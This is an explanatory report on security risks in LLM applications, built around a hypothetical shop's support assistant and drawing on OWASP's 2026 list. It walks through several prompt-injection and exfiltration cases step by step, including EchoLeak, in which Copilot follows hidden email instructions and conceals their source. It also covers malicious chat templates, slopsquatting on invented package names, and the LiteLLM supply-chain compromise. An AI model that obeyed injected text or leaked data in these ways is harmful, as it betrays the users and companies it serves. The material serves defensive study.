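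Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. While each tester worked on a coding task, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session but fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that automatically reviews commands blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also sells the classifier, and attackers can design commands to get past it. In tests by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, the classifier missed 7% of crafted attacks even after improvements. Still, the drop from 17% to 5% is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and it suggests that each extra request makes the others less useful.

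People do read approval requests that seem worth reading. When Claude Code presented a whole plan for approval, users rejected it 39% of the time, though perhaps more because of taste than security. The shop should require approval only for a few large refunds, and show staff the customer's complaint, the amount and the card each time. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

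MCP servers can label their tools as read-only or destructive, which helps the host decide when to ask the user for approval. These labels are only hints, and a malicious server can label a tool that deletes files as read-only. A host can reasonably use labels from a company's own servers to skip some approval requests, but it should ignore any label from an unknown server that marks a tool as safe.

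### Sandboxes, scoped credentials and the Agent Control Standard

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which a program can reach only certain files and network addresses. It is the best protection against a malicious package, because a skill can't steal a login key that the sandbox doesn't contain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability. They also do little to protect the refund tool, because the shop has to let it reach the payment system, and a fraudulent refund uses the same connection as a legitimate one.

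Scoped credentials, which work only for particular actions and data, cover that case because the payment system itself rejects anything outside the limits. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that the credentials should also expire quickly and be easy to revoke, so that a thief has little time to use them. The drawback is the administrative work, since a company with 40 tools has to decide what each one needs and keep those decisions up to date. For tools that move money or open private records, scoped credentials are worth setting up before any other defence because they don't depend on a model's judgement or a tired employee's attention.

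OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is an attempt to enforce such limits across different agent products. It describes hooks, which are points where an agent platform lets a separate safety policy check what the agent is doing. A policy might block any refund larger than the order price, or any outgoing email after the agent has read text from a stranger. With these hooks, a company could write a rule once for agents from several suppliers.

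Forkast reports that the security company Zenity originally developed the standard. The OWASP GenAI Security Project announced the standard's donation on 2 September 2026. It is still young, and the version launched on 27 May was numbered 0.1.0, according to Fogel (2026), writing for Pillar Security, a founding contributor to the standard. Microsoft has a separate Agent Control Specification with the same initials, so buyers should check which "ACS" a supplier means.

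Hooks can enforce rules more reliably than a system prompt, but only for actions that pass through them. If an agent may run shell commands, the policy can check the request to start a script but may not cover everything the script then does, so a company that allows such scripts still needs to run them in a sandbox. Companies that use the standard must also choose their own rules. With one assistant and one refund tool, the shop can enforce its limits more simply in the payment code. A company that runs dozens of agents from different suppliers would gain more from the standard, provided those suppliers adopt it.

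## How do a model's outputs become an attack?

A model's replies can do harm, as well as its tool calls. Another program displays, stores or runs each reply the support assistant writes. A line of script in a reply does nothing in a plain text file, but a browser runs it if it is in a web page. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* compares passing on such text unchecked to giving users indirect access to extra functions.

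### Programs that interpret the text

Suppose the shop's staff can read the assistant's replies on an internal web page. A fraudster's email gets the assistant to write a script into a reply, and the page inserts the reply unchanged. The script runs in the browser of whoever opens the page, and may be able to read orders or issue refunds under that person's login. Programmers call this cross-site scripting. The usual defence is encoding, which replaces characters that have a special meaning with codes for displaying them, so the browser shows the script as text.

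Encoding a whole reply would also turn its real links and bold type into visible code. A page that needs formatting can use a sanitiser instead, which keeps a short list of harmless tags and discards everything else. A content security policy sent with the page adds a second barrier by listing the places from which the browser may load scripts, images and other material.

The parameterised query described earlier protects a database when the model supplies only a value, such as an order number. It doesn't help when the model writes the entire query, as it might when a manager asks which kettles were returned most often in March. The shop then has to rely on a read-only database login limited to the tables the manager is allowed to see.

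A command line also gives some characters a special meaning. A semicolon can end one command and start another. If the assistant names a customer's photo and the application pastes that name into a command that resizes pictures, a semicolon in the name could start a second command. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists running an attacker's code on a company's servers among the possible consequences. The application can prevent this by starting the resizing program directly, without a command line, and passing the name as a separate argument. It should also accept only letters and digits in the name, since a name with slashes could point to a file in another folder.

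Many developers run coding agents in a terminal, a text window for entering commands. Terminals treat certain character sequences, called ANSI escape codes, as instructions. According to MITRE, attackers can use them to change colours, clear the screen or draw fake prompts, and in some terminals to run code. A hostile tool could therefore hide a line that the developer needs to see before approving an action. Trail of Bits' *Deceiving users with ANSI terminal codes in MCP* (2025) reports that the tested version of Claude Code did not filter these codes out of tool descriptions or outputs. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* recommends caret notation, which replaces each control character with visible characters that the terminal doesn't act on. The agent's program can still add its own colours afterwards.

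### Images and links that carry data out

Chat windows commonly display Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. To show an image, the model writes a web address and the browser immediately fetches the picture from it. If an injection makes the model add private data to the end of an address on the attacker's server, the browser sends the data to that server when it requests the picture, even if no picture exists. A link works the same way, except that someone has to click it.

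Microsoft (2025) describes both routes, along with data theft through tool calls. It also mentions a slower method that works when the attacker can observe the effect of a tool call. The injection makes the model either call the tool or not, which leaks one bit at a time.

Vendors have known about these leaks for years. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw that a researcher found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in February 2024. A phishing email made Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon stopped displaying links in its Q assistant for businesses to address a similar problem. Google's Gemini doesn't display images from outside addresses, according to a Google statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx. Such rules are easy to enforce, but users lose some useful links and pictures.

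### EchoLeak, from email to image

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that a single email from a stranger could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, files and chats. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes each step:

1. The attacker's email contained instructions that seemed to be meant for the employee. It never mentioned AI or Copilot, and Microsoft's injection classifier let it through.
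2. The email repeated the instructions under many headings, such as staff leave and the induction of new employees. This made Copilot more likely to retrieve the email, whatever the employee asked about. The employee had to ask a question but didn't have to open the email.
3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context window and added it to a web address. The email also told it never to refer to the email, so the answer gave no sign of where the instructions had come from.
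4. Copilot removed links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter missed a variant of Markdown that puts the address on a separate line.
5. The same variant worked for images, which the browser tried to load without a click.
6. Copilot's content security policy blocked images from unknown sites but allowed many of Microsoft's own. One of these belonged to a Teams service that fetches any address it receives. The browser contacted Teams, and Teams delivered the data to the attacker's server.

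Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the researchers published it in June, and reported no known attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, compare eight defences against the steps of the attack, using published accounts and no experiments. They rate four as stopping the last step, the automatic leak: a list of permitted addresses, a strict content security policy, a proxy that loads only approved images, and human review. They rate keeping outside emails out of retrieval as failing to stop it. But elsewhere they write that the attack fails by design if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The second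 statement is more convincing, because instructions that never enter the context window can't affect the answer. However, Copilot could then no longer answer a question that needs both a supplier's email and an internal file.

The attack would have been easiest to stop in the chat window. If the window had blocked every image whose address the model had written, the data would not have left automatically. The block would have had to cover Microsoft's own addresses, since the Teams service forwarded requests. Removing Teams from the permitted list would have stopped only the version of the attack that used it. The researchers had already found a SharePoint service that also forwarded requests, although the employee first had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site.

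A better link filter would also have worked, and it would have blocked the version that needed a click. Copilot's filter checked for only one way of writing a link, but the chat window rendered several. An application can avoid this mismatch by converting the Markdown to HTML before filtering, because the conversion turns every variant into the same kind of tag.

These fixes in the chat window don't help if the request comes from somewhere else. In ShadowLeak, a related 2025 flaw, a hidden instruction in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent visit an address that contained data from the user's inbox. The agent ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request might not have appeared in the user's browser or the employer's monitoring. An agent like this needs limits on the addresses its server may contact, but these are hard to set for a tool that has to read the web. Willison had admired the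 design of Claude's web-fetching tool for avoiding such leaks, but in 2026 Ayush Paul found a flaw in it.

### When a false answer leads to an action

A model's output can cause a security problem even if it contains no code, link or injected instruction. Suppose a customer asks about a late parcel, and the model wrongly concludes that the courier has lost it. The assistant then refunds the correct amount to the customer's card, and the shop loses the money even though the refund was within every limit set on the refund tool.

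OWASP's 2026 entry on misinformation covers errors of this kind. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant reports a serious flaw that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP's remedies include basing answers on current, authoritative sources and verifying claims before acting on them. In the parcel example, the payment code could check the courier's system to see whether the parcel is lost, and ignore the model's output on that point.

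An attacker doesn't have to cause such errors to profit from them. It's enough to predict them, and models make some mistakes very predictably.

### Invented software packages

Programmers build software from packages, pieces of ready-made code that they download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. When a model writes code, it names the packages the code needs, and sometimes names one that doesn't exist.

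In *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples and compared the package names with complete lists from the two registries. Of 2.23 million package mentions, 19.7% were invented, and these included 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented packages was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. They presented the study at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, but the models date from 2023 and 2024.

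An attacker can use these mistakes to spread malware. They ask popular models thousands of programming questions, collect the package names in the answers and look for ones that nobody has registered. They upload malware under one of those names. Anyone with an email address can do this, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads. Later, a developer asks a similar question, gets the same name and installs the package, which can run the attacker's code during installation. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

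The attack depends on models repeating their mistakes. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages each model mentioned did not exist. DeepSeek, the only open-weight model of the five, was no worse than the rest. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Churilov took package names from the code and its installation commands, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages they needed. The test questions may also have been in the newer models' training data.

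All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' products. Attackers seem to have been slow to exploit this. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. If the models suggested these 25 as often as the others, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered name, and most of those may be harmless. Attackers would choose the most common names, though. At least 23 other names the models suggested had hosted malware, which the registries later removed.

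Small models that people run on their own computers do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight of them and found that 24.7% of the Python packages in their code didn't exist. Retrieval brought this down to 11.5%.

Agents can install an invented package without a developer reading its name. Eriksen (2026), in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, traced one case to a batch of 47 model-written skills that someone published in October 2025. Two of them contained an instruction to run "react-codeshift", a blend of the names of two real tools. People copied the skills until 237 code repositories contained the instruction. Eriksen registered the name with an empty package in January 2026, then saw one to four downloads a day and attributed them to agents following the skills.

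The same thing happens with whole repositories. When a user asks a coding assistant to copy a GitHub project, the assistant often has to guess the owner's name. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that models invented the owner for 92% of recent popular projects and that an attacker could register some of the resulting addresses.

Checking that a package exists before installing it catches an invented name only if nobody has registered it. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), a detector flagged 179 of 823 package suggestions from local models as invented, and about half of the flagged names were already on PyPI. Those packages aren't necessarily malicious, since the detector relied on suspicious-looking package details and some of the names resemble those of well-known projects. A company is safer if its agents can install only packages that someone has reviewed, although developers will have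 to wait for reviews of new packages.

### What a check can guarantee

Microsoft distinguishes deterministic defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from probabilistic ones, which make it less likely to succeed. Encoding and format checks are deterministic because they apply the same rule to every output, regardless of the output's meaning. Filters that assess meaning, such as a second model that checks replies for private data, are probabilistic.

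| Check on the output | In the shop | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | The staff page encodes every reply | The browser displays the reply as text | The reply is false |
| Format validation | A refund must be a number no higher than the order price | No other amount reaches the payment system | The kettle was never cracked |
| List of permitted addresses | Replies may link only to the shop's returns pages | No reply links directly to another site | A permitted page forwards visitors elsewhere |
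| Filter for meaning | A second model looks for other customers' details | Nothing, but it catches some leaks | The model has disguised the details |

Encoding and validation rules work only if they fit the program that receives the model's output. Encoding output for the text of a web page doesn't make it safe in a database query, so the application has to encode or validate separately for each destination.

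An output can also follow a format rule and still be harmful or wrong. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to prevent invented package names altogether by monitoring a model as it writes. If the monitor allows only names on a list, the model can't produce any others, but the list could include malware that someone has already registered or a genuine package that does the wrong job.

Filters for meaning are weaker against a deliberate attacker, who can tell the model to spell a secret backwards or turn it into a string of digits. Reddy and Gujral suggest also flagging long, random-looking strings, which may be disguised data, but a tracking number can look similar. A filter for meaning is still useful to the shop because format rules can't catch a polite, correctly encoded reply that promises a customer a free replacement the shop doesn't offer.

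## How are model files, libraries and servers attacked?

An attacker can take over an LLM application without sending the model any text. The model comes in a file, libraries connect it to other software, and a server handles the requests. Tampering with any of these can expose every password on the machine. Some attackers want to steal the model itself or use it at someone else's expense.

### Model files that run code

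Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. Although a model file consists mostly of numbers, a pickle file also contains instructions for rebuilding the object, which Python carries out when it loads the file. These instructions can import and call Python functions (Qin, Li and colleagues, *DITTO*, 2026). Legitimate files use them to reassemble the model's layers, but an attacker can use them to run operating-system commands while the file is loading, before anyone has typed a prompt.

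Safer formats contain no such instructions. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public collection of models, released one called safetensors in 2022. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that safetensors encodes only the weights, so loading it takes very few kinds of operation. GGUF, a format popular for running LLMs on personal computers, also stores data in a fixed layout.

To make pickle safer, newer versions of PyTorch, the main library for building models, by default let a file call only a short list of approved functions. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 15.4% had at least one model that the restricted loader would refuse. Some libraries turn the protection off so that their models will load, and their users may not notice.

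Newer models use pickle less. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories. Qin and colleagues found them in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The second figure leaves out older repositories, which people still download, so comparing the two overstates how far pickle has declined.

### What scans of public models have found

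Hugging Face scans pickle files by comparing the functions they import with lists of safe and dangerous ones. This causes many false alarms because the same function can be harmless in one file and part of an attack in another. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 files in their sample that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. The scanner also failed to read seven test files, which were packaged so that a machine-learning library would find the pickle instructions but the scanner wouldn't.

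Scanners also miss real malware. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (halaali198, 2026) describes a pickle file that gave an attacker remote control of the computer that loaded it. People downloaded the file 108 times in three days, and none of the platform's scanners had flagged it. It was only 10.2 kilobytes, far too small to contain an LLM.

Qin and colleagues built a scanner that simulates loading a model file and uses an LLM to assess how the file uses each suspicious function. It caught all 92 malicious files in their benchmark and wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the 959 harmless ones. However, the LLM reads text from the suspect file, so an attacker could try prompt injection on the scanner.

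The latest large scan covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. About 226,000 of them contained GGUF models, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total.

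These attacks worked even though GGUF files can't run operating-system commands when they load. Programs that load GGUF ignore anything after the last weights, so one attacker added a Windows program to the end of two files, where it did nothing by itself. But a GGUF file also includes a chat template, which arranges each conversation into the text the model reads. A few days after uploading the files, the attacker changed their templates so that the model would start every answer with a command for the user to run. That command extracted and started the hidden program. In the other three models, a trigger phrase made the template insert a fake instruction for an agent to download and run a script.

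Safetensors files can't hide a program this way, because the loader rejects any file with extra data. But models in that format also have chat templates, usually in a separate file, so they are open to the other half of the attack.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an identical copy of one file was still available that day on Ollama, another source of models.

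Other counts are much higher. The software-security company JFrog (2026) reported 495 malicious models on Hugging Face. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models as of April 2025. Protect AI flags any file that could run code, whatever its purpose, while Düzgün counted only malicious GGUF models. None of these figures is an estimate of all the malware on the site.

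A safe file format doesn't protect a user who runs a malicious script that comes with the model. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026) exposed a fake copy of an OpenAI model whose instructions told users to run a loading script. On Windows, the script installed a program that stole browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, but The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports suspicions that someone had inflated the download count. A company that hosts its own model should check who published it and try it first on a computer with no stored passwords and no network connection.

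### From a security scanner to stolen credentials

The shop rents its model, so it never loads a model file, but its code still depends on libraries. One popular choice is LiteLLM, which lets a program call many companies' models in the same way. In March 2026, attackers used LiteLLM to steal credentials from the computers that installed it:

1. **They compromised a tool that LiteLLM used.** The attackers had already tampered with Trivy, a program that scans software for vulnerabilities. LiteLLM's automated build system used Trivy without fixing its version, so it ran the compromised one.
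2. **The tool exposed LiteLLM's publishing credentials.** LiteLLM ran its security scans in the same environment as its releases, and the publishing passwords were in settings that any program there could read. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, write that the attackers got the passwords this way. Both run LiteLLM.
3. **The attackers published malware as LiteLLM.** At 10:39 UTC on 24 March, they uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI, the Python package registry. Thirteen minutes later they uploaded 1.82.8, which included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, even for a program that doesn't use LiteLLM.
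4. **The malware collected passwords.** It searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and login keys, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update*.
5. **A mistake in the malware exposed it.** The new file started so many copies of itself that it crashed a computer at the company FutureSearch, whose researchers then found the malware. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) puts the discovery at 11:48.

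LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI runs the registry and received its first report 79 minutes after the upload. The malicious versions had more than 119,000 downloads while they were available. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so the number of victims was probably much smaller.

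The attackers never changed LiteLLM's public source code, so reading it would not have revealed the malware. A lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, would have kept the new versions out. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version. LiteLLM's official server image was unaffected because its developers had specified exact package versions.

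PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore packages published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have blocked both versions. It would also delay urgent fixes, so teams need an exception for security updates.

Uninstalling the package doesn't undo the theft. Datadog Security Labs advises assuming that all credentials on any computer that installed it were exposed. The owner has to replace every password and key that the malware could have read.

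### A missing permission check in a gateway

LiteLLM also works as a gateway, a server that passes an organisation's requests on to model companies. The gateway holds the organisation's API keys, the secret codes that identify it to those companies. In October 2026, researchers at Check Point described a flaw in the gateway, CVE-2026-35029. (A CVE number identifies an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws.)

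Only administrators should have been able to change the gateway's settings, but part of the program didn't check whether the user was an administrator. Anyone with an ordinary account could change the settings, make the gateway load their own code, and take over the server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Warning Over High-Risk Security Vulnerabilities* quotes a manager at the security company Black Duck calling these "familiar application security failures". Making the models more resistant to prompt injection would not have stopped the attack.

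Check Point found a second flaw, CVE-2026-59823, that let users redirect the gateway's requests, which contained the API keys, to their own server. TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives this flaw a severity score of 5.3 out of 10, compared with 8.7 for the missing check, but it could still be very expensive for an organisation with large model bills. A firewall that let the gateway contact only the model companies it uses would have blocked the redirection.

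LiteLLM fixed both flaws in version 1.83.9. After the March attack, the project had advised users to stay on a version known to be safe, such as 1.82.6. A team that did so and never upgraded would have avoided the malware but kept both flaws. Teams therefore have to review and update their lock files regularly.

Arghire (2026) reports in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that attackers have exploited a flaw in Langflow, a tool for assembling LLM applications. The flaw lets anyone run code on the server without logging in.

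### What hashes and signatures prove

Checking a download against its published hash works only if the attacker can't change that hash too. Hashes also help identify known malware. KIberblick recognised the copy on Ollama from its hash without downloading the model. However, a list of malware hashes catches only exact copies.

A publisher creates a digital signature from a file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. LiteLLM began signing its server images after the March attack. If users check the signatures, an intruder who steals only the upload password can no longer pass off a fake image as genuine.

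A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed that exact file. If LiteLLM had kept a signing key next to its publishing passwords, the attackers could have stolen both. A publisher can also sign malware deliberately, or unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor from poisoned training data. An old version still passes the signature check even after someone discovers a flaw in it.

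The signature also has to cover every file the application loads, because checking a signature on the weights alone would not reveal a changed chat template or loading script in another file. These checks don't help the shop verify its rented model, because it never receives the model file.

A bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software, with their versions and preferably their hashes. For a model, it can also include the original model, any adapters and the training datasets. It helps a company find out quickly whether an attack affects it, but doesn't prevent attacks. LiteLLM is often installed as part of another product, such as an agent framework, so on 24 March many companies may not have known that they used it. A complete, up-to-date list would have let them search for LiteLLM instead of inspecting every computer. Such a list is hard to keep complete, especially when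 a model producer won't disclose its training data.

### Stealing the weights

Someone who copies a model's weights can run the model without the producer's safeguards or usage limits, and the producer can't take the copy back. The thief can also use the weights to design attacks, such as the altered photographs described earlier.

An attacker may need only a leaked access token to steal a model's weights. In 2025, JFrog found 17,637 access tokens exposed in public software collections, and 3,260 of them still worked. JFrog's *The AI governance gap* (2026) reports that tokens for Hugging Face were the most likely to work, at 87%. If a token gives access to a company's private models, anyone who finds it can download them.

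Large models take time to copy. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. At one gigabit per second, a thief could copy it in about 19 minutes. If the server could send out only 10 megabits per second, copying it would take 31 hours, which gives the owner a chance to notice. At that speed, a thief could still copy a 200-megabyte adapter in under three minutes. Limits on outgoing data therefore help protect large models, while protecting small adapters depends more on restricting who can open the file, as NIST's AI profile recommends for weights.

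### Imitating a model by asking it questions

A competitor can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights. The competitor sends the model many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model on them. The imitation is usually weaker than the original and does best on the kinds of question the competitor asked.

This can be cheap. Suppose a model costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and the competitor sends a million prompts. If each prompt and each answer has 500 tokens, the input costs $1,000 and the output $5,000. If the competitor spreads the prompts over 1,000 accounts, each account sends 1,000 prompts, which could easily pass for ordinary use.

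Protecting the weights file doesn't prevent this, because the competitor uses the service as any customer would. A producer can look for groups of accounts that share payment details or send similar prompts. It can also withhold the probabilities behind each answer, because they would help the competitor's model learn faster. Both measures affect honest customers, since some need those probabilities and many businesses send large batches of similar prompts.

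The support assistant is hardly worth imitating, but a company that has fine-tuned a model on years of expert decisions could lose much more if an attacker imitated that model.

### Running up the bill

Stealing an API key is the simplest way to run up a victim's bill, a risk that OWASP lists under unbounded consumption. The model company bills the key's owner no matter who sends the requests, and it usually doesn't check who is calling in any other way. The LiteLLM malware searched environment variables, the settings where many applications keep these keys.

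An attacker without a key can send the application requests that are easy to write but take a lot of computation to answer. Invicti reports that the 2026 OWASP entry focuses on this imbalance, which reasoning models and chains of tool calls make worse. A company that runs its own model may face an outage instead of a bill. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw in vLLM, a program for running models on a server, that let anyone exhaust the server's memory without logging in.

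Agents are especially exposed because one request can lead to many model calls. Suppose the shop pays the same token prices as the competitor. For each email, its assistant starts with 5,000 tokens of instructions, tool descriptions and customer text. Each call produces 500 output tokens, which together with the tool's result add 2,000 tokens to the context window. The application sends the entire context again with every call, so the third call has 9,000 input tokens and the hundredth has 203,000.

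The assistant makes three calls to handle an ordinary email, but 100 when an attacker asks it to check every past order separately and compare the results.

| | Ordinary email | Hostile email |
|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 3 | 100 |
| Total input tokens | 21,000 | 10,400,000 |
| Total output tokens | 1,500 | 50,000 |
| Cost of one email | $0.06 | $21.30 |
| Cost of 20 emails | $1.14 | $426 |

The hostile email makes about 33 times as many calls but costs more than 370 times as much. (Many model companies charge less for input they have recently processed, which would reduce both bills.)

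If the shop accepts at most 20 emails an hour from each sender, an honest customer could never cost it more than about a dollar an hour, but an attacker could cost it $426 an hour without exceeding the limit. A limit of one email an hour would still let an attacker cost the shop $21.30 an hour, and it would block customers who reply promptly. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends such quotas, but Invicti notes that the 2026 list also calls for spending caps and token-based limits because counting requests is no longer enough.

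With a spending cap of $50 a day, the application calculates the highest possible cost before each call, using the number of input tokens and the maximum length of the answer. It refuses any call that could push the day's total past $50. It also has to reserve that amount while the call runs, or several conversations could pass the check at the same moment and together exceed the cap. The attacker then can't cost the shop more than $50 a day, however many emails they send.

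A daily cap alone gives the attacker an easy way to shut down the assistant, because the third hostile email would use up the $50. The shop could also cap each email at $0.50, which allows 12 calls, four times what an ordinary email needs, before a staff member takes over. If the shop also capped each sender at $2 a day, an attacker would need at least 25 addresses to use up the daily budget. Some honest customers with complicated complaints would also reach these limits and have to wait for a person.

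A thief with the shop's API key can contact the model company directly and bypass the caps in the shop's code. The shop's account with the model company therefore also needs a cap, one that blocks further requests rather than only sending a warning. A cap in a gateway would not be enough, because an attacker who took over the gateway through CVE-2026-35029 might be able to remove it. The shop should also give each application its own key and cap, so that a thief who uses up the assistant's budget doesn't stop the other applications.

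## Which components are attacked most in practice?

There is no reliable public count of attacks on each component of LLM applications. The best-documented attacks with real victims target the libraries, plugins and servers around the model. It is much less certain how often hostile text manipulates a live assistant, because such attacks rarely leave a public record. The largest body of evidence is the incident data behind OWASP's 2026 list, which sorts incidents by risk rather than component.

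### How OWASP built its ranking

Earlier editions of the list relied on practitioners' votes alone. For 2026, OWASP also gathered 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson told ReversingLabs that the project built classifiers to read the records and found that 6,639 (86%) had enough detail to sort. He said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the ranking.

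The votes of hundreds of practitioners still counted for three quarters of the result, and the incidents for one quarter. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leads' view that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of people who do the work. The weight given to incidents was enough to move an entry when the incidents and the votes differed sharply.

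Neither Wilson's account nor OWASP's announcement gives an error rate for the classifiers. Even a low error rate could distort the smaller categories. If 50 of the 6,639 records truly belong in a category and the classifiers wrongly add 1% of the others, the category gains about 66 false records and more than doubles in size. Kraishan's scan of MCP servers produced many false warnings, which shows why checking results by hand matters.

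OWASP's count also depends on what it classed as an incident, and the term can be used broadly. A public dataset of almost the same size, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, had 7,725 entries in June 2026. Besides attacks on real victims, it includes published software flaws, researchers' demonstrations, the findings of simulated attacks, and an entry for each type of test attack in garak, NVIDIA's tool for probing LLMs. OWASP's announcement doesn't mention this dataset, so the similar size may be a coincidence.

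OWASP's corpus has at least part of the same problem, because vulnerability databases list flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. Some coverage calls all 7,714 records "real-world incidents", which probably overstates how many caused harm.

### What moved between 2025 and 2026

The last column of the table comes from a diagram in the 2026 edition, which places each risk at the start, middle or end of an attack.

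| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | Change | Role in an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 0 | Entry point |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 0 | Final impact |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | Up 3 | Amplifier |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | Down 1 | Entry point |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | Down 1 | Entry point |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | Up 4 | Final impact |
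| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Up 2 | Final impact |
| Hidden Context Exposure (2025: System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | Down 1 | Amplifier |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | Down 1 | Amplifier |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | Down 5 | Amplifier |

Unbounded consumption climbed furthest, rising four places in Invicti's list of changes. Invicti says excessive agency climbed furthest, but in the same list excessive agency rose three places.

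The three risks that rose in the ranking rose for different reasons. According to Help Net Security, unbounded consumption rose because practitioners now worry more about costs and exhausted resources. Misinformation rose because of the incident record, and excessive agency rose because of both practitioners' concerns and the incident record. A higher rank therefore does not always mean more attacks, and for unbounded consumption it mainly reflects a change of opinion.

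A drop in rank can also be misleading. Improper output handling fell five places even though OWASP widened the entry. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell because everything above it became more urgent, not because handling outputs had become safe.

In the OWASP GenAI Security Project's announcement, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls excessive agency the risk on which experts and the record agree most clearly. Zenity benefits from this view because it sells protection for agents, but Help Net Security's account supports him. Larry Maccherone objects to the risk's high rank, arguing that an agent with less freedom is also less able to find and repair its own security gaps. His objection concerns the remedy and does not explain the incidents.

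### Where the vote and the record disagree

Practitioners voted prompt injection the top risk, but it would not have made the top ten if risks were ranked only by recorded incidents. Misinformation ranked near the top by incidents despite placing near the bottom of the vote, a gap that Invicti calls the widest on the list.

The published weights don't fully explain why prompt injection stayed first. It came first in the vote and at best eleventh in the record, so a weighted average of its ranks would be at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Invicti reports that the vote and the record matched fully on sensitive information disclosure. If disclosure came second in both, its average would be 2 and it would rank above prompt injection. OWASP presumably used scores that gave prompt injection a wide lead in the vote, or made a final adjustment by judgement. In either case, prompt injection ranks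 first because of practitioners' opinions.

Those opinions may be right. Patel points out that the votes reflect what practitioners worry about, while the incidents show what has gone wrong. A shop deciding how to limit refunds needs to know both how bad an attack could be and how often attacks have happened.

### Does good defence hide prompt injection?

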